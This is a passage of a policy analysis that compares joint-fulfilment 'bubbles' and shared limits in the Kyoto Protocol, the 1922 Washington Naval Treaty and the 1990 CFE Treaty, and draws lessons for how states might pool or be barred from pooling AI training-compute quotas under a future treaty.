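In 2012 Kyoto's parties agreed on a second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020. The EU, its members and Iceland promised to keep their average emissions 20 percent below their base-year level. They based the figure on EU laws from 2009 that were already in force.

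This time the EU kept part of the total for itself. Since 2013 the trading system has had one cap for all participating countries, and companies buy many of their allowances at auction. The Commission could no longer tell in advance how many allowances would end up in each country, as it explained in a memorandum reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2013)768* (2013). Emissions within the trading system therefore counted against a common amount held by the EU, and each country had its own amount for everything else:

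EU's amount = joint amount − sum of the national amounts

The national amounts depended mainly on income. Under the Commission's proposal, a country with average income per person would cut these other emissions by 12 percent from their 2005 level. The richest would cut them by 20 percent, and Bulgaria, the poorest, could increase them by 20 percent. Phylipsen and Blok explain that making the cuts wherever they were cheapest would have cost the poorer countries a larger share of their income.

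The bubble also gave its members some protection from a new rule. Kyoto's parties had decided to cancel any part of a country's allowance that would let its yearly emissions rise above their average for 2008 to 2010. The EU declared that it would apply the rule only to its members' combined total. The Commission estimated the joint allowance at 4,632 million tonnes a year, below the earlier average of 4,782 million, so it expected the EU to lose nothing. If the rule had been applied to each country, members whose targets let their emissions rise could have lost part of their allowances. Merging compute quotas would likewise free each state from its individual limit.

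By 2020 the EU's emissions were 31 percent below their 1990 level, according to the European Commission.

### Iceland joins from outside

Iceland is not an EU member, but it takes part in the trading system. In June 2009 it asked to join the bubble for the second period, and the parties signed an agreement on 1 April 2015.

Iceland has so few people that one aluminium smelter can noticeably raise national emissions. During the first period, it relied on a special exemption for large single projects in small countries, which let it leave out about 14 percent of its emissions. Morel and Shishlov calculate that it would otherwise have had to buy units. Once Iceland was in the bubble, its heavy industry's emissions under the trading system counted against the EU's common amount.

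Like Iceland, the five neighbours in the compute example want a single project that is too big for a small country's limit. But Kyoto's parties could be generous to Iceland because only total emissions mattered to them.

The agreement, published by the European Union (2015), gave Iceland 15,327,217 tonnes for the eight years, or about 1.9 million a year. The allocation covered only emissions outside the trading system and could be adjusted for land use in 1990. Iceland had to apply most of the EU's 2013 regulation on monitoring and reporting greenhouse gases, and any detailed rules the Commission later made under it.

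A committee of all the parties could add further EU laws to the list, but only by consensus, so Iceland could block any addition. But if Iceland objected to an addition or broke the agreement, it would have to meet its own 20 percent target alone, with its heavy industry included. No party could end the agreement before the period was over and the accounts were settled.

### The United Kingdom leaves

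The same agreement lists the United Kingdom as a member of the bubble, with 2.74 billion tonnes, about an eighth of all the national amounts. The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020 but stayed in the bubble. EU law continued to apply to it during a transition that ended with the commitment period on 31 December 2020, and its duties under the joint agreement lasted until the final accounts.

The dates were convenient, because if the United Kingdom had left fully in 2017, it would have kept its share of the joint target for three more years while the EU's court and regulators lost most of their power over the country. Neither Article 4 nor the agreement with Iceland sets out how a group should handle such a departure. The problem would be more serious for a compute bubble, since a departing state might own part of the data centre and have a copy of the model.

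For the years after 2020, the United Kingdom and the EU set separate targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement. In December 2020 the United Kingdom submitted a target of cutting emissions by 68 percent by 2030, and the EU submitted one of at least 55 percent for its remaining 27 members.

### Acting jointly under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement kept a shorter version of joint fulfilment. Under Article 4(16), states that agree to act jointly must notify the secretariat of their terms, including each member's emission level, when they submit their targets. Article 4(17) makes each state responsible for its own level. Under Article 4(18), if the states act together with a regional organization that is itself a party, the organization shares responsibility for each state's level.

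The Paris Agreement's provisions on acting jointly include no test of members' combined emissions like Kyoto's and no rule on members that join or leave. The agreement does not legally oblige countries to achieve their targets, so it has less need for such rules. The EU and its members have used the provisions. Norway and Iceland agreed in 2019 to apply the EU's main climate laws up to 2030 and work towards their targets together with it, but no group without the EU at its centre appears to have used the provisions.

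### What a looser coalition would lack

The EU's members shared a legal system long before they formed a bubble. The 2002 decision relied on a general duty in the EU's founding treaty, which required every member to do what was needed to meet the joint target and to avoid anything that might endanger it. The Commission could take a government to the European Court of Justice, which could fine it for ignoring a judgment. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable means of enforcement. Canada left the protocol after calculating that buying enough units to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Poplawski-Stephens points out that it could also have stayed, missed its target and carried the shortfall, with a penalty, into the next period.

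The five neighbours could sign a contract and name an arbitrator, but the arbitrator would have no other leverage over a government that refused to pay. An EU member that defied the court would risk its standing in a union it depended on for trade, subsidies and much else.

States that pool their compute quotas would find the EU's common monitoring easier to copy. EU members send their emissions figures to the European Commission every January. According to the Commission, the EU's environment agency, statistical office and research centre check the figures before the joint report goes to the UN in April. Monitoring a shared data centre is fairly simple, because all the partners can have staff and meters on the site. They would have more trouble checking the chips that each of them keeps at home.

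Money helped the EU in several ways. Members that missed their targets could afford to buy units, and a fund for poorer members already paid for transport and environmental projects. In the second period the EU shared auction income between countries but did not give factories in poorer countries extra allowances, which would have given those factories an unfair advantage. A compute coalition could likewise compensate a member with money instead of a larger share of the machine. But it could not make up for an excess afterwards, as Spain and Austria did, because the model would already be trained.

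The EU also had practice in bargaining. Phylipsen and Blok give much of the credit for the 1997 deal to the EU's existing institutions and to its presidency, which made one government responsible for producing a proposal. States that come together only to train a model would have to build trust while arguing over their shares.

The agreement with Iceland offers a partial substitute for all this. It held Iceland, which is outside the EU, to its promises mainly through an automatic fallback to its own target. A compute bubble could similarly return any member that broke the rules to its own quota. This threat would deter a state that was still waiting for the model, but it would be much less effective once the run was finished and every member had a copy of the weights.

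## The proposed American bubble with Russia and the problem of unused allowances

The small island states had accepted Article 4 believing that only the EU would use it. But as soon as the talks ended, the chief American negotiator announced a plan to share emission rights with Russia and four other countries. Russia was an attractive partner because its limit was far above what it was likely to emit.

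### Where the surplus came from

Kyoto let Russia and Ukraine emit as much per year, on average, from 2008 to 2012 as they had in 1990. Russia had proposed this target itself, according to the negotiating positions listed by Wold and colleagues. But the Soviet economy collapsed soon after 1990. Paltsev (2000), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, reports that carbon emissions in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union fell by 34 percent between 1990 and 1997. The treaty therefore gave these countries allowances for emissions that had already stopped, a surplus that critics called "hot air".

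Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania could also measure their targets from years before 1990, when their emissions were even higher. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, calculate that these earlier base years turned Eastern Europe's average target from a 7 percent cut into a 3 percent increase relative to 1990 levels.

Forecasts of the surplus varied widely because nobody knew how fast the Russian economy would recover or which fuels it would burn. Victor and colleagues used six scenarios. Rapid growth fuelled by coal would leave Russia and Ukraine almost no surplus. In the central scenario, which expert reviewers thought most likely, a slow recovery would leave them surplus allowances worth between $22 billion and $170 billion over the five years. In *An assessment of the EU proposal for ceilings*, Zhang (2000) used governments' projections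 and got a low figure, partly because Russia officially expected its emissions to return almost to their 1990 level.

Most of these authors counted tonnes of carbon. The table converts their figures to carbon dioxide, at 3.67 tonnes for each tonne of carbon.

| Estimate | Countries | Surplus per year (million tonnes of CO₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues, lowest scenario | Russia and Ukraine | 9 |
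| Victor and colleagues, central scenario | Russia and Ukraine | 820 |
| US Energy Information Administration (1999), cited by Victor and colleagues | Former Soviet Union | 1,190 |
| Zhang | All countries with a projected surplus | 385 |
| Paltsev, range of published estimates | Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 550 to 1,830 |
| Morel and Shishlov, calculated afterwards | Formerly communist countries with targets | 2,220 |

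The last figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Morel and Shishlov measured how far emissions of all greenhouse gases had fallen by 1997, while most of the forecasts covered only carbon dioxide from fuel in 2008 to 2012. Still, the forecasts seem to have been too low. The central scenario forecast a Ukrainian surplus of about 880 million tonnes over the five years, and Morel and Shishlov put the actual surplus at 2,612 million. The other gases can explain only a small part of that gap.

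### Was the umbrella a bubble?

Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation, said at a press conference that several countries had agreed "in concept" to form "an umbrella for trading of the new emissions rights" (*Under Secretary of State Eizenstat on New Kyoto Climate Protocol*, The Planning Report, 1997). The members would be the United States, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Australia and Russia, and others could join.

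The protocol offered two main ways to transfer surplus allowances to another country. Countries could form a bubble under Article 4, or they could use emissions trading under Article 17, in which each member would have kept its own limit and bought or sold allowances. Victor and colleagues list both articles among the possible routes.

The documents suggest that the group planned to trade emissions under Article 17 rather than fulfil its commitments jointly under Article 4. Eizenstat spoke of an "emissions trading group" and did not mention Article 4. In June 1998 the same six governments, with Iceland and Norway, circulated a joint paper in Bonn on rules for international emissions trading. Paltsev's list of the group's members in 2000 also includes Ukraine. No known document shows these governments choosing Article 4, though they could have, so "American bubble" is a loose name for an emissions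 trading group.

Trading also suited the United States and Russia better than a bubble. A bubble's members had to fix their shares at ratification, so the two countries would have had to divide a surplus years in advance, when forecasts of the surplus for Russia and Ukraine ranged from 12 million to 1,117 million tonnes of carbon. With trading, a buyer could wait to see how much it needed.

### How sharing an unused allowance raises emissions

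Suppose states X and Y may each emit 100 units over the period. X emits only 70, while Y is on course for 120. If each has to comply alone, Y must cut 20 units, and together they emit 170. If they form a bubble, their joint limit is 200, so they can emit 190 and Y doesn't have to cut anything. Y could get the same result by buying 20 units from X under Article 17.

The increase in emissions is the smaller of X's unused allowance and Y's excess:

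min(30, 20) = 20

Zhang makes the same point about Russia. Selling hot air raises emissions above what they would have been without trading, but not above the total the treaty allows.

One objection is that X's spare units would have been used eventually even without a sale. Kyoto let countries save them for a later period, so a sale might only bring forward emissions that would have happened anyway. Victor and colleagues doubted that Russia and Ukraine would save much. Governments were going to renegotiate the targets for each period, and a country visibly holding a large surplus could expect a tighter target next time, so it had good reason to sell while it could.

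Another objection is that the surplus helped secure agreement on the treaty. Morel and Shishlov say that the negotiators in 1997 knew about the surplus and expected the United States to buy much of it. They count it among the special rules that brought more countries into the treaty. If the United States accepted a 7 percent cut only because it expected to buy Russian allowances, it is misleading to compare those purchases with a world where it met the same target at home. Without the surplus, it might have insisted on a weaker target.

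### The dispute over ceilings

Article 17 says that trading must be "supplemental to domestic actions", without saying how much trading that permits. The EU wanted a number. In May 1999 its ministers backed a plan under which, as Pollution Online (1999) reported, each country would make at least half of its reductions at home. The actual formulas, which Zhang sets out, were more complicated. A country could sell no more than

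5% × (5 × base-year emissions + assigned amount) ÷ 2

A buyer's ceiling was the higher of this amount and half the gap between its assigned amount and five times its emissions in any one year from 1994 to 2002. A country could exceed its ceiling if it could prove it had made larger cuts through its own policies since 1993.

For example, suppose that X and Y both emitted at a rate of 100 units per five years in the base year, and that Y's rate had reached 120 by 2002. X could sell 5 units and Y could buy 10. X's ceiling would not rise, because its emissions fell through economic collapse rather than policy.

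| Arrangement | X emits | Y emits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each complies alone | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| Trading under the EU's ceilings | 70 | 105 | 175 |
| Trading without ceilings | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| Bubble under Article 4 | 70 | 120 | 190 |

The EU mainly feared that rich countries would comply only on paper. The Independent's *How much hot air should we allow the Americans to buy?* asked whether the United States might buy so much that it could meet its target without doing anything in practice. The worry was reasonable, since in Zhang's model, with no ceilings, the United States buys 81 percent of its required reduction and Japan 95 percent. Zhang gives two further reasons for the EU's position. Higher costs at home would push industry to develop cleaner technology, and developing countries would be more willing to accept limits of their own if the countries with the highest emissions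 per person cut first.

The Americans and their allies replied that trading would achieve the same total at lower cost, as it had with acid rain in the United States. They also accused the EU of going back on the Kyoto bargain, in which it had asked for numerical limits and then accepted a text without them. Pollution Online quoted an Australian view that the plan would "effectively" neuter the trading rules.

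Their sharpest complaint concerned the last row of the table. According to edie's *US criticises EU move to limit emissions trading*, the State Department said that European countries claimed an "unlimited capacity to trade emissions rights among themselves" inside their bubble, while proposing to restrict every flexible arrangement except their own. The EU also meant to use both its bubble and international trading. A policy paper carried by EU Monitor argued that having a bubble did not prevent the Community from participating fully in international trading.

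Zhang's calculations partly support this complaint. The ceilings would have let the United States buy no more than about a third of its required reduction, while the EU as a whole could have bought 139 percent of its own and France 1,266 percent. The EU's projected emissions were already close to its limit, partly because the bubble had moved allowances to the members whose emissions were growing fastest. Some other causes were accidental. Denmark's ceiling, for example, was raised by its high emissions in 1996, when it burned extra coal because Norway and Sweden were short of hydroelectric power. The plan would also have saved the EU money, since the ceilings would have lowered the price of allowances while hardly restricting EU purchases.

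The EU could have answered that its bubble contained much less slack. In the official projections Zhang used, the EU was only 2.6 percent above its total limit for 2010, while the other rich countries were 25.6 percent above theirs. A merger with Russia would have released far more unused allowances than the EU's internal transfers did. But the difference was one of degree, because the EU had some hot air of its own from East Germany, and a spare allowance has the same effect on the climate whichever country uses it. The Americans were right that the two arrangements deserved the same treatment, but this was not a reason to reject ceilings, since the parties could have applied them to both.

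An unsigned draft reproduced in *Issues Related to Article 4*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, proposed that any limit on trading under Article 17 apply equally to transfers inside a bubble. The draft appears to be an amendment to the compromise paper that the president of the climate talks at The Hague issued in November 2000. It would also have stopped members of a bubble from saving spare allowances while another member needed them, and stopped all members from trading if one failed to meet the conditions for trading.

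Zhang estimated that the EU's ceilings would keep only a third of the hot air off the market, and Paltsev concluded that they would do little to reduce total emissions and would have a substantial economic cost. Both relied on forecasts of the surplus that proved too low. Each seller's ceiling was about 5 percent of its base-year emissions, however large its surplus was. By a rough calculation, the formerly communist countries together could have sold about 270 million tonnes a year. The ceilings would therefore have held back almost nine tenths of the surplus that Morel and Shishlov later calculated, which was 2,220 million tonnes a year.

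### Marrakesh and after

The talks at The Hague failed, and in March 2001 the new American president, George W. Bush, rejected the protocol. The EU then needed Japan and Russia, since the treaty could take effect only if ratifying countries accounted for at least 55 percent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Paltsev had argued in 2000 that Russia could not credibly threaten to leave by itself, but the American withdrawal made that threat credible.

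The EU gave up its numerical ceilings. The Marrakesh Accords, the detailed rules that governments agreed in November 2001, say only that domestic action must be "a significant element" of each country's effort. They also required each country to keep an unsellable reserve of allowances equal to 90 percent of its assigned amount or five times its latest reviewed annual emissions, whichever was lower. This stopped countries from selling allowances they would need, but it didn't stop them from selling hot air. X's reserve would be 70 units, so it could sell all 30 of its spare units.

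With the largest expected buyer gone, most of the surplus went unsold, though some countries found buyers. Estonia sold 72.6 million allowances for €388 million, mostly to governments and companies in Austria, Spain, Luxembourg and Japan, according to Morel and Shishlov. Ukraine sold 47 million under a similar scheme and turned many more into credits for projects that were supposed to reduce emissions. It had so many allowances to spare that it lost nothing by giving a project too much credit. Ukraine used the most lenient baseline it could for nitrous oxide cuts at chemical plants, while France, which had few allowances to spare, used a much stricter one. Ukraine still had about four fifths of its surplus at the end of 2013.

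The parties dealt with the rest at Doha in 2012, much as Victor and colleagues had predicted. Countries could carry their spare allowances into the second period, up to 7 billion tonnes in all, but could use them only for emissions above their new targets and trade very few of them. Several governments promised not to buy any. Russia, the largest holder, took no target for the second period. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, had warned in *Too hot to handle?* that cancelling the surplus against Russia's will might drive the country out of a new treaty.

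The umbrella might have had the effect the EU feared. Morel and Shishlov calculate that if the United States and Canada had taken part, the industrialised countries would still have met their combined limit at their actual level of emissions, but without the hot air they would have missed it by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year. The hot air did little harm mainly because the United States stayed out.

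### Unused compute

A compute quota too small to use alone is also an unused allowance. If none of the five neighbours would have trained anything with its own 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, merging raises the compute they use from zero to 10²⁵ FLOP without changing the global total of quotas. If each would have trained a small model anyway, merging only concentrates the same compute in one run.

Whether the extra use matters depends on how the drafters chose the global total. If they thought full use of every quota would be safe, the neighbours are only using what the treaty already allows. If they gave large states more because they expected small states to leave their quotas idle, a merger pushes total use above the level they planned for.

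Small neighbouring states that want to pool their compute quotas have a better claim than Russia had. Russia did not need its spare allowances, so a ban on selling them would have cost it only money. A small state may badly want to train a model and have no way to use its quota except by pooling it. The case is weaker for a state that has no chips, engineers or plans of its own and lends its quota to a richer partner for a fee, because that is much closer to Russia selling allowances it did not need.

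A factory could burn more coal as soon as it had the allowances, but a compute coalition would still have to obtain the chips. Saving also works differently with compute. If a treaty let states save unused FLOP, each neighbour could train the 10²⁵ model alone after five years. Drafters who want quotas to limit the size of models would therefore have to restrict saving as well as merging.

One remedy, modelled on the American air-pollution rules, is to count only the part of a quota that a state has been using. That would keep unused quota out of the bubble, but a state that had never trained a model would have nothing to contribute, and such states may have the best case for combining quotas. A ceiling on how much quota each member can contribute, like the EU's limit on sellers, would be less harsh. Drafters would do better to settle this before they hand out the quotas, since Kyoto's parties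 took until 2012 to restrict a surplus they had known about in 1997.

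## Shared totals and separate limits in the 1922 naval treaty and the 1990 treaty on forces in Europe

Kyoto's parties could let the members of a bubble divide their total however they liked, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. The danger from weapons depends on how the total is divided. One very large battleship can be more dangerous than several smaller ones, and 13,000 tanks in one army are more dangerous than the same number spread over eight. Two arms treaties therefore combined shared totals with separate limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size of each ship, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 restricted how much any one state could own.

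### Total tonnage and the size of a ship

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships larger than any they had. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to abandon these programmes. Article IV of the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), limits the total tonnage of each power's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Article V forbids any new capital ship over 35,000 tons.

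| Power | Total (tons) | Number of 35,000-ton ships | Largest new ship (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 35,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 35,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 35,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 35,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 35,000 |
| France and Italy, if merged | 350,000 | 10 | 35,000 |
| All five, if merged | 1,715,000 | 49 | 35,000 |

The last two rows are hypothetical, since the treaty had no procedure for merging totals. If Italy had given France its whole allowance, France could have had ten of these ships instead of five, but none could have been bigger. In the notation used earlier for compute, the limit on each ship is the ceiling C, and the largest possible ship is min(S, C). Every power's total was already at least five times C, so adding to it would not have allowed a larger ship.

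The two limits also applied separately within each navy. France and Italy attached notes to their building schedules, reserving the right to use their tonnage as they saw fit within both limits. France could have built seven ships of 25,000 tons. Italy's schedule shows 45,000 tons of new construction starting in a single year, which required at least two ships.

Some existing ships already exceeded the size limit. Britain kept the *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, because the limit covered only ships built or acquired later. The negotiators defined a ship's weight as its weight when fully equipped and ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. They also let navies add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines. A training ceiling would raise the same questions about how to treat models that already exceed it, which operations to count,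 and how to treat improvements made after the main training run.

### "By, for, or within the jurisdiction of"

Article V forbade a power to acquire an oversized ship, and forbade anyone to construct one "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a power. A government therefore could not buy such a ship abroad, order one from a foreign yard, or let a private yard on its territory build one for somebody else. The article would have been easy to evade if it had covered only ships that a navy built for itself.

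Several other articles support this rule. Article XV applied the size limits to ships built for countries outside the treaty, and Article XVI required the power building such a ship to tell the others about the contract and the date work began. Article XVII barred a power at war from taking over a warship that its yards were building for another country. Britain had done this in 1914 with two battleships meant for the Ottoman Empire, which it renamed *Agincourt* and *Erin*. Both are on the treaty's scrapping list.

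Article XVIII of the 1922 treaty forbade giving, selling or otherwise transferring a warship to a foreign navy. A power with more ships than it could keep had to scrap the excess rather than pass it to an ally. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, let countries sell emissions allowances they did not need.

A compute treaty could borrow the wording of Article V and forbid any training run above the ceiling that is carried out by a party, for a party, or within a party's jurisdiction. The five neighbours could not then avoid the ceiling through joint ownership. The state that hosted their data centre would break the rule because the run took place on its territory, and the other four because the run was for them. Renting machines in a sixth country would not help either. The wording would still leave a gap if a country outside the treaty trained the model and sold access to it over the internet,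 since a customer who only sends queries has arguably not acquired anything.

The counterpart of Article XVIII would be a ban on giving a model's weights to another state. It would be harder to enforce than the naval rule, because a state can hand over a copy of the weights unnoticed and keep the original. When a navy sells a battleship, it no longer has the ship, and other states can see where it went.

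The naval treaty had no inspectors. The powers told one another the tonnage, dimensions and building dates of each new ship, and the names of the ships due for replacement. That was reasonable for battleships, which took about three years to build according to the treaty's schedules, so rivals had time to notice a violation and respond. A large training run can be over in 90 days, so a compute treaty would need inspectors in place before the run began.

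### The British Empire as a bubble

One of the five quotas was a single total for the whole British Empire, even though Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India each had their own signatory and Arthur Balfour, who led Britain's delegation, signed a second time for South Africa. This worked much like a bubble, but with less disclosure than Kyoto later required. The treaty does not list a share for any part of the Empire or specify who would be responsible if one part built too much. The other powers probably saw little need for either, since they could expect the Empire's ships to fight together.

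The Empire had to scrap 20 capital ships and give up four more that it was building or planning. One of the 20 was HMAS *Australia*, which was then eight years old and the Australian navy's only capital ship. The navy sank it off Sydney in April 1924, a method of disposal the treaty allowed. Another was the *New Zealand*, which New Zealand had paid for and the Royal Navy operated. The treaty allowed the Empire to build two new battleships, and both went to the Royal Navy.

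Australia therefore lost its entire battle fleet, a single ship, and got none of the new tonnage. The loss mattered less because the ship was already out of active service and the treaty also limited the Japanese fleet, which worried Australians most. But if Australia had wanted a replacement, it could not have cited a published share of the tonnage, which a rule like Kyoto's Article 4 would at least have required.

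A compute bubble would face this kind of decision repeatedly. If quotas must shrink every year to keep up with better algorithms, the five neighbours will have to agree each year on whose chips to switch off. Without fixed shares, the weakest member is likely to lose out.

The single quota gave the Empire some flexibility. Article XVIII bans transfers to a "foreign Power", and Australia presumably did not count as one, so Britain could move warships to the Australian navy but not to the French one.

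### Aircraft carriers and cruisers

Aircraft carriers had separate totals: 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. Article IX limited each carrier to 27,000 tons, except that each power could build up to two of 33,000 tons. It could convert these from capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap.

The stated reason was to save money, as the United States and Japan both had big unfinished hulls. The Americans converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the *Akagi* and the *Amagi*, and replaced the *Amagi* with the *Kaga* after an earthquake wrecked it in 1923. All five ships had been on the scrapping lists.

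The exception raised the size limit by 22 percent but left the totals unchanged. Two carriers of 33,000 tons used up almost half of the American allowance. France could have used up its whole allowance on one carrier of 33,000 tons and one of 27,000. The American ships came out at about 36,000 tons each, a third above the normal limit, because the navy also claimed the 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for protection against aircraft and submarines.

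States with half-finished data centres would probably ask for similar treatment under a compute treaty. If the drafters agreed, they could copy the better features of Article IX, which fixed the number and maximum size of the exceptions and counted them against the total. They would also have to prevent anyone from adding one exception to another.

The 1922 treaty limited the size of each cruiser but set no total. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. The powers gave up on limiting the number of cruisers and agreed only on a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for each ship. Navies soon adopted that maximum as the standard size. Similarly, if a treaty capped the size of each training run but set no quotas, every state that can afford it could train as many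 models as possible just below the cap.

The totals for capital ships and carriers lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand) kept the 35,000-ton limit on ship size and the phrase "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of". Britain, France and the United States signed it without setting new totals. Japan stayed out and in 1937 began building a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

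A ceiling may be easier to renew than a set of quotas because it is the same for everyone. Quotas rank countries, and governments resent a low rank. When France ratified the Washington treaty in 1923, it declared that the totals did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests.

### Equal totals for two alliances

The CFE Treaty was a response to the large armies facing each other across Europe at the end of the Cold War. Twenty-two states signed it in November 1990 to make a surprise attack or a large offensive impossible. It covered tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), divides the parties into the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.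 Each group could have up to 20,000 tanks.

The CFE negotiators set group totals because allies might attack with their combined forces, and then left each group to divide its total among its members. The EU, by contrast, asked for a joint target under Kyoto because it wanted the freedom to share that target among its members.

The Warsaw Pact states settled their shares in a separate treaty signed in Budapest (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment*, 1990), while NATO's members settled theirs through consultations. The NATO figures below come from a US government analysis of the treaty on forces in Europe (Federation of American Scientists, *Article VI*), and the American figure covers only tanks in Europe.

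| Warsaw Pact | Tanks | NATO | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 13,150 | Germany | 4,166 |
| Poland | 1,730 | United States | 4,006 |
| Bulgaria | 1,475 | Turkey | 2,795 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1,435 | Greece | 1,735 |
| Romania | 1,375 | Italy | 1,348 |
| Hungary | 835 | France | 1,306 |
| | | United Kingdom | 1,015 |
| | | Nine others | 2,771 |
| Not allocated | 0 | Not allocated | 858 |
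| **Group limit** | **20,000** | **Group limit** | **20,000** |

A state could change its level by giving all the other parties 90 days' notice, but the group's levels could never add up to more than 20,000 tanks. The Warsaw Pact had allocated its whole total, so if Hungary wanted 100 more tanks, another member, say Poland, had to lower its level from 1,730 to 1,630 before Hungary's rose or at the same time. The Budapest agreement also required the consent of every interested member. NATO had left 858 tanks unallocated, so its members could add that many between them before any of them had to lower its level.

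The CFE Treaty was much stricter than Kyoto about unused allowances. In a Kyoto bubble, one member's unused tonnes automatically cover another's excess. Under Article VII of the CFE Treaty, a state's allies gained no right to more tanks when it owned fewer than its level allowed. In an example from the US analysis, the United States may have 1,000 tanks but has only 500. Germany could not simply add the other 500 to its own. If NATO had allocated its whole total, some ally would have to lower its official level before Germany could raise its own.

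Each state was also solely responsible for its own level. If Hungary had kept 900 tanks, it would have broken the treaty even if the Warsaw Pact as a whole was thousands below its limit. A CFE group was therefore only partly a bubble, since its members divided a common total but each had to stay within its own share.

This approach would keep idle compute quotas from passing unnoticed to other states, but it would not stop states from openly combining their quotas. For example, four of the five neighbours could formally lower their quotas to zero while the fifth raised its own to 10²⁵ FLOP.

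### The limit on one state's share

Article VI of the CFE Treaty restricts this kind of transfer by allowing no single state more than 13,300 tanks, about a third of the 40,000 that the two groups could have between them. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, Western governments in March 1990 envisaged a limit of 30 percent, or 12,000 tanks.

The rule applied to everyone but affected only the Soviet Union, whose level of 13,150 tanks was just below the limit. The other five members of the Warsaw Pact had 6,850 tanks between them. If they had given up all of these, the Soviet Union could have taken only 150. A White House fact sheet in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* describes this as the provision that constrained Soviet forces most.

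Kyoto had nothing similar, though Japan, the United States and their allies had proposed a limit on how much of the burden members could shift. In a compute treaty, a limit on one state's share would address a different problem from a ceiling on the size of a training run. Suppose a rich state already has 30 percent of the global total and rents quotas from a dozen poor ones until it has 45 percent. It could do this without any single run exceeding the ceiling, but a limit of one third would stop it. The five neighbours each have only a small share, so a limit on shares would not affect them, and only a ceiling could stop their large run.

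Shares are also harder to define for compute than for tanks. A tank belongs to one army, whereas every partner in a joint training run can receive the whole model. A state that has only 20 percent of the chips but supplies the engineers might decide everything the facility trains. Drafters would have to count the quota a state controls in practice as well as the quota it formally holds.

### Limits on place and readiness

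The CFE Treaty also restricted where tanks could be. The US analysis, continued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, describes four zones, each inside the next. A group could have at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units, and no more than 7,500 of those in the innermost zone, which included Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Separate limits covered the northern and southern edges of Europe, so that neither group could move its whole force there.

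The remaining tanks had to stay in storage, behind a fence with no more than three gates. An owner had to give 42 days' notice before taking any out, except for maintenance, and each group could have at most 550 out at once. A compute treaty could similarly let states own more chips than they were allowed to run, provided that the surplus stayed switched off in monitored storage. A limit on the chips at each site could prevent a coalition from assembling all its chips in one place.

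### Dividing the Soviet share

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before the treaty took effect. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had already become independent and refused to join, because they regarded the Soviet troops on their soil as an occupying army. The other parties agreed that those troops' weapons would still count against the Soviet limit. The breakup left eight new states with Soviet equipment in the treaty's area and a joint claim to 13,150 tanks.

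A history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists describes how the Soviet successor states divided the Soviet Union's weapons allowance under the 1990 treaty. Russia first argued that it alone needed to ratify the treaty and could make adjustments with the others afterwards. The other governments insisted that every new state join in its own right. Russia then asked for two thirds of the ground weapons, which Ukraine in particular opposed. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war with each other, both complained that the proposed division gave them too few tanks.

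The eight states reached agreement in Tashkent in May 1992. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992) allowed Russia 6,400 tanks, or 49 percent of the total, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia were allowed 220 each, Moldova 210 and Kazakhstan none. These figures add up to exactly 13,150. A state that wanted to raise its level needed the agreement of all the other interested states.

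The fixed total helped because the eight could not settle their dispute by giving themselves more tanks. Outsiders also helped by keeping up the pressure through monthly meetings at NATO headquarters and an American negotiator's tour of the capitals. Members of a compute bubble could avoid most of this bargaining by publishing each member's share at the start, as the Kyoto Protocol required.

The limits on where forces could be stationed were harder to carry over to the Soviet successor states. The northern and southern zones had included four Soviet military districts, two of which were now in Russia. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia could keep only 700 active tanks in those two districts. Russia soon objected, and the parties relaxed the rule in 1996.

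### From group totals to national ceilings

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, but the treaty still placed its former members in one group. In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO. Adding their levels brought the total that the alliance's members could have to 22,664 tanks, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Entitlements, Holdings and Proposed National Ceilings (NCs)* (2000). This did not break the treaty, because the limit of 20,000 applied to the western group of 1990, not to the enlarged NATO. Kyoto's rule on enlargement similarly kept countries that joined the EU later out of the existing bubble. But Russia now faced an alliance entitled to more tanks than the treaty's original balance had allowed.

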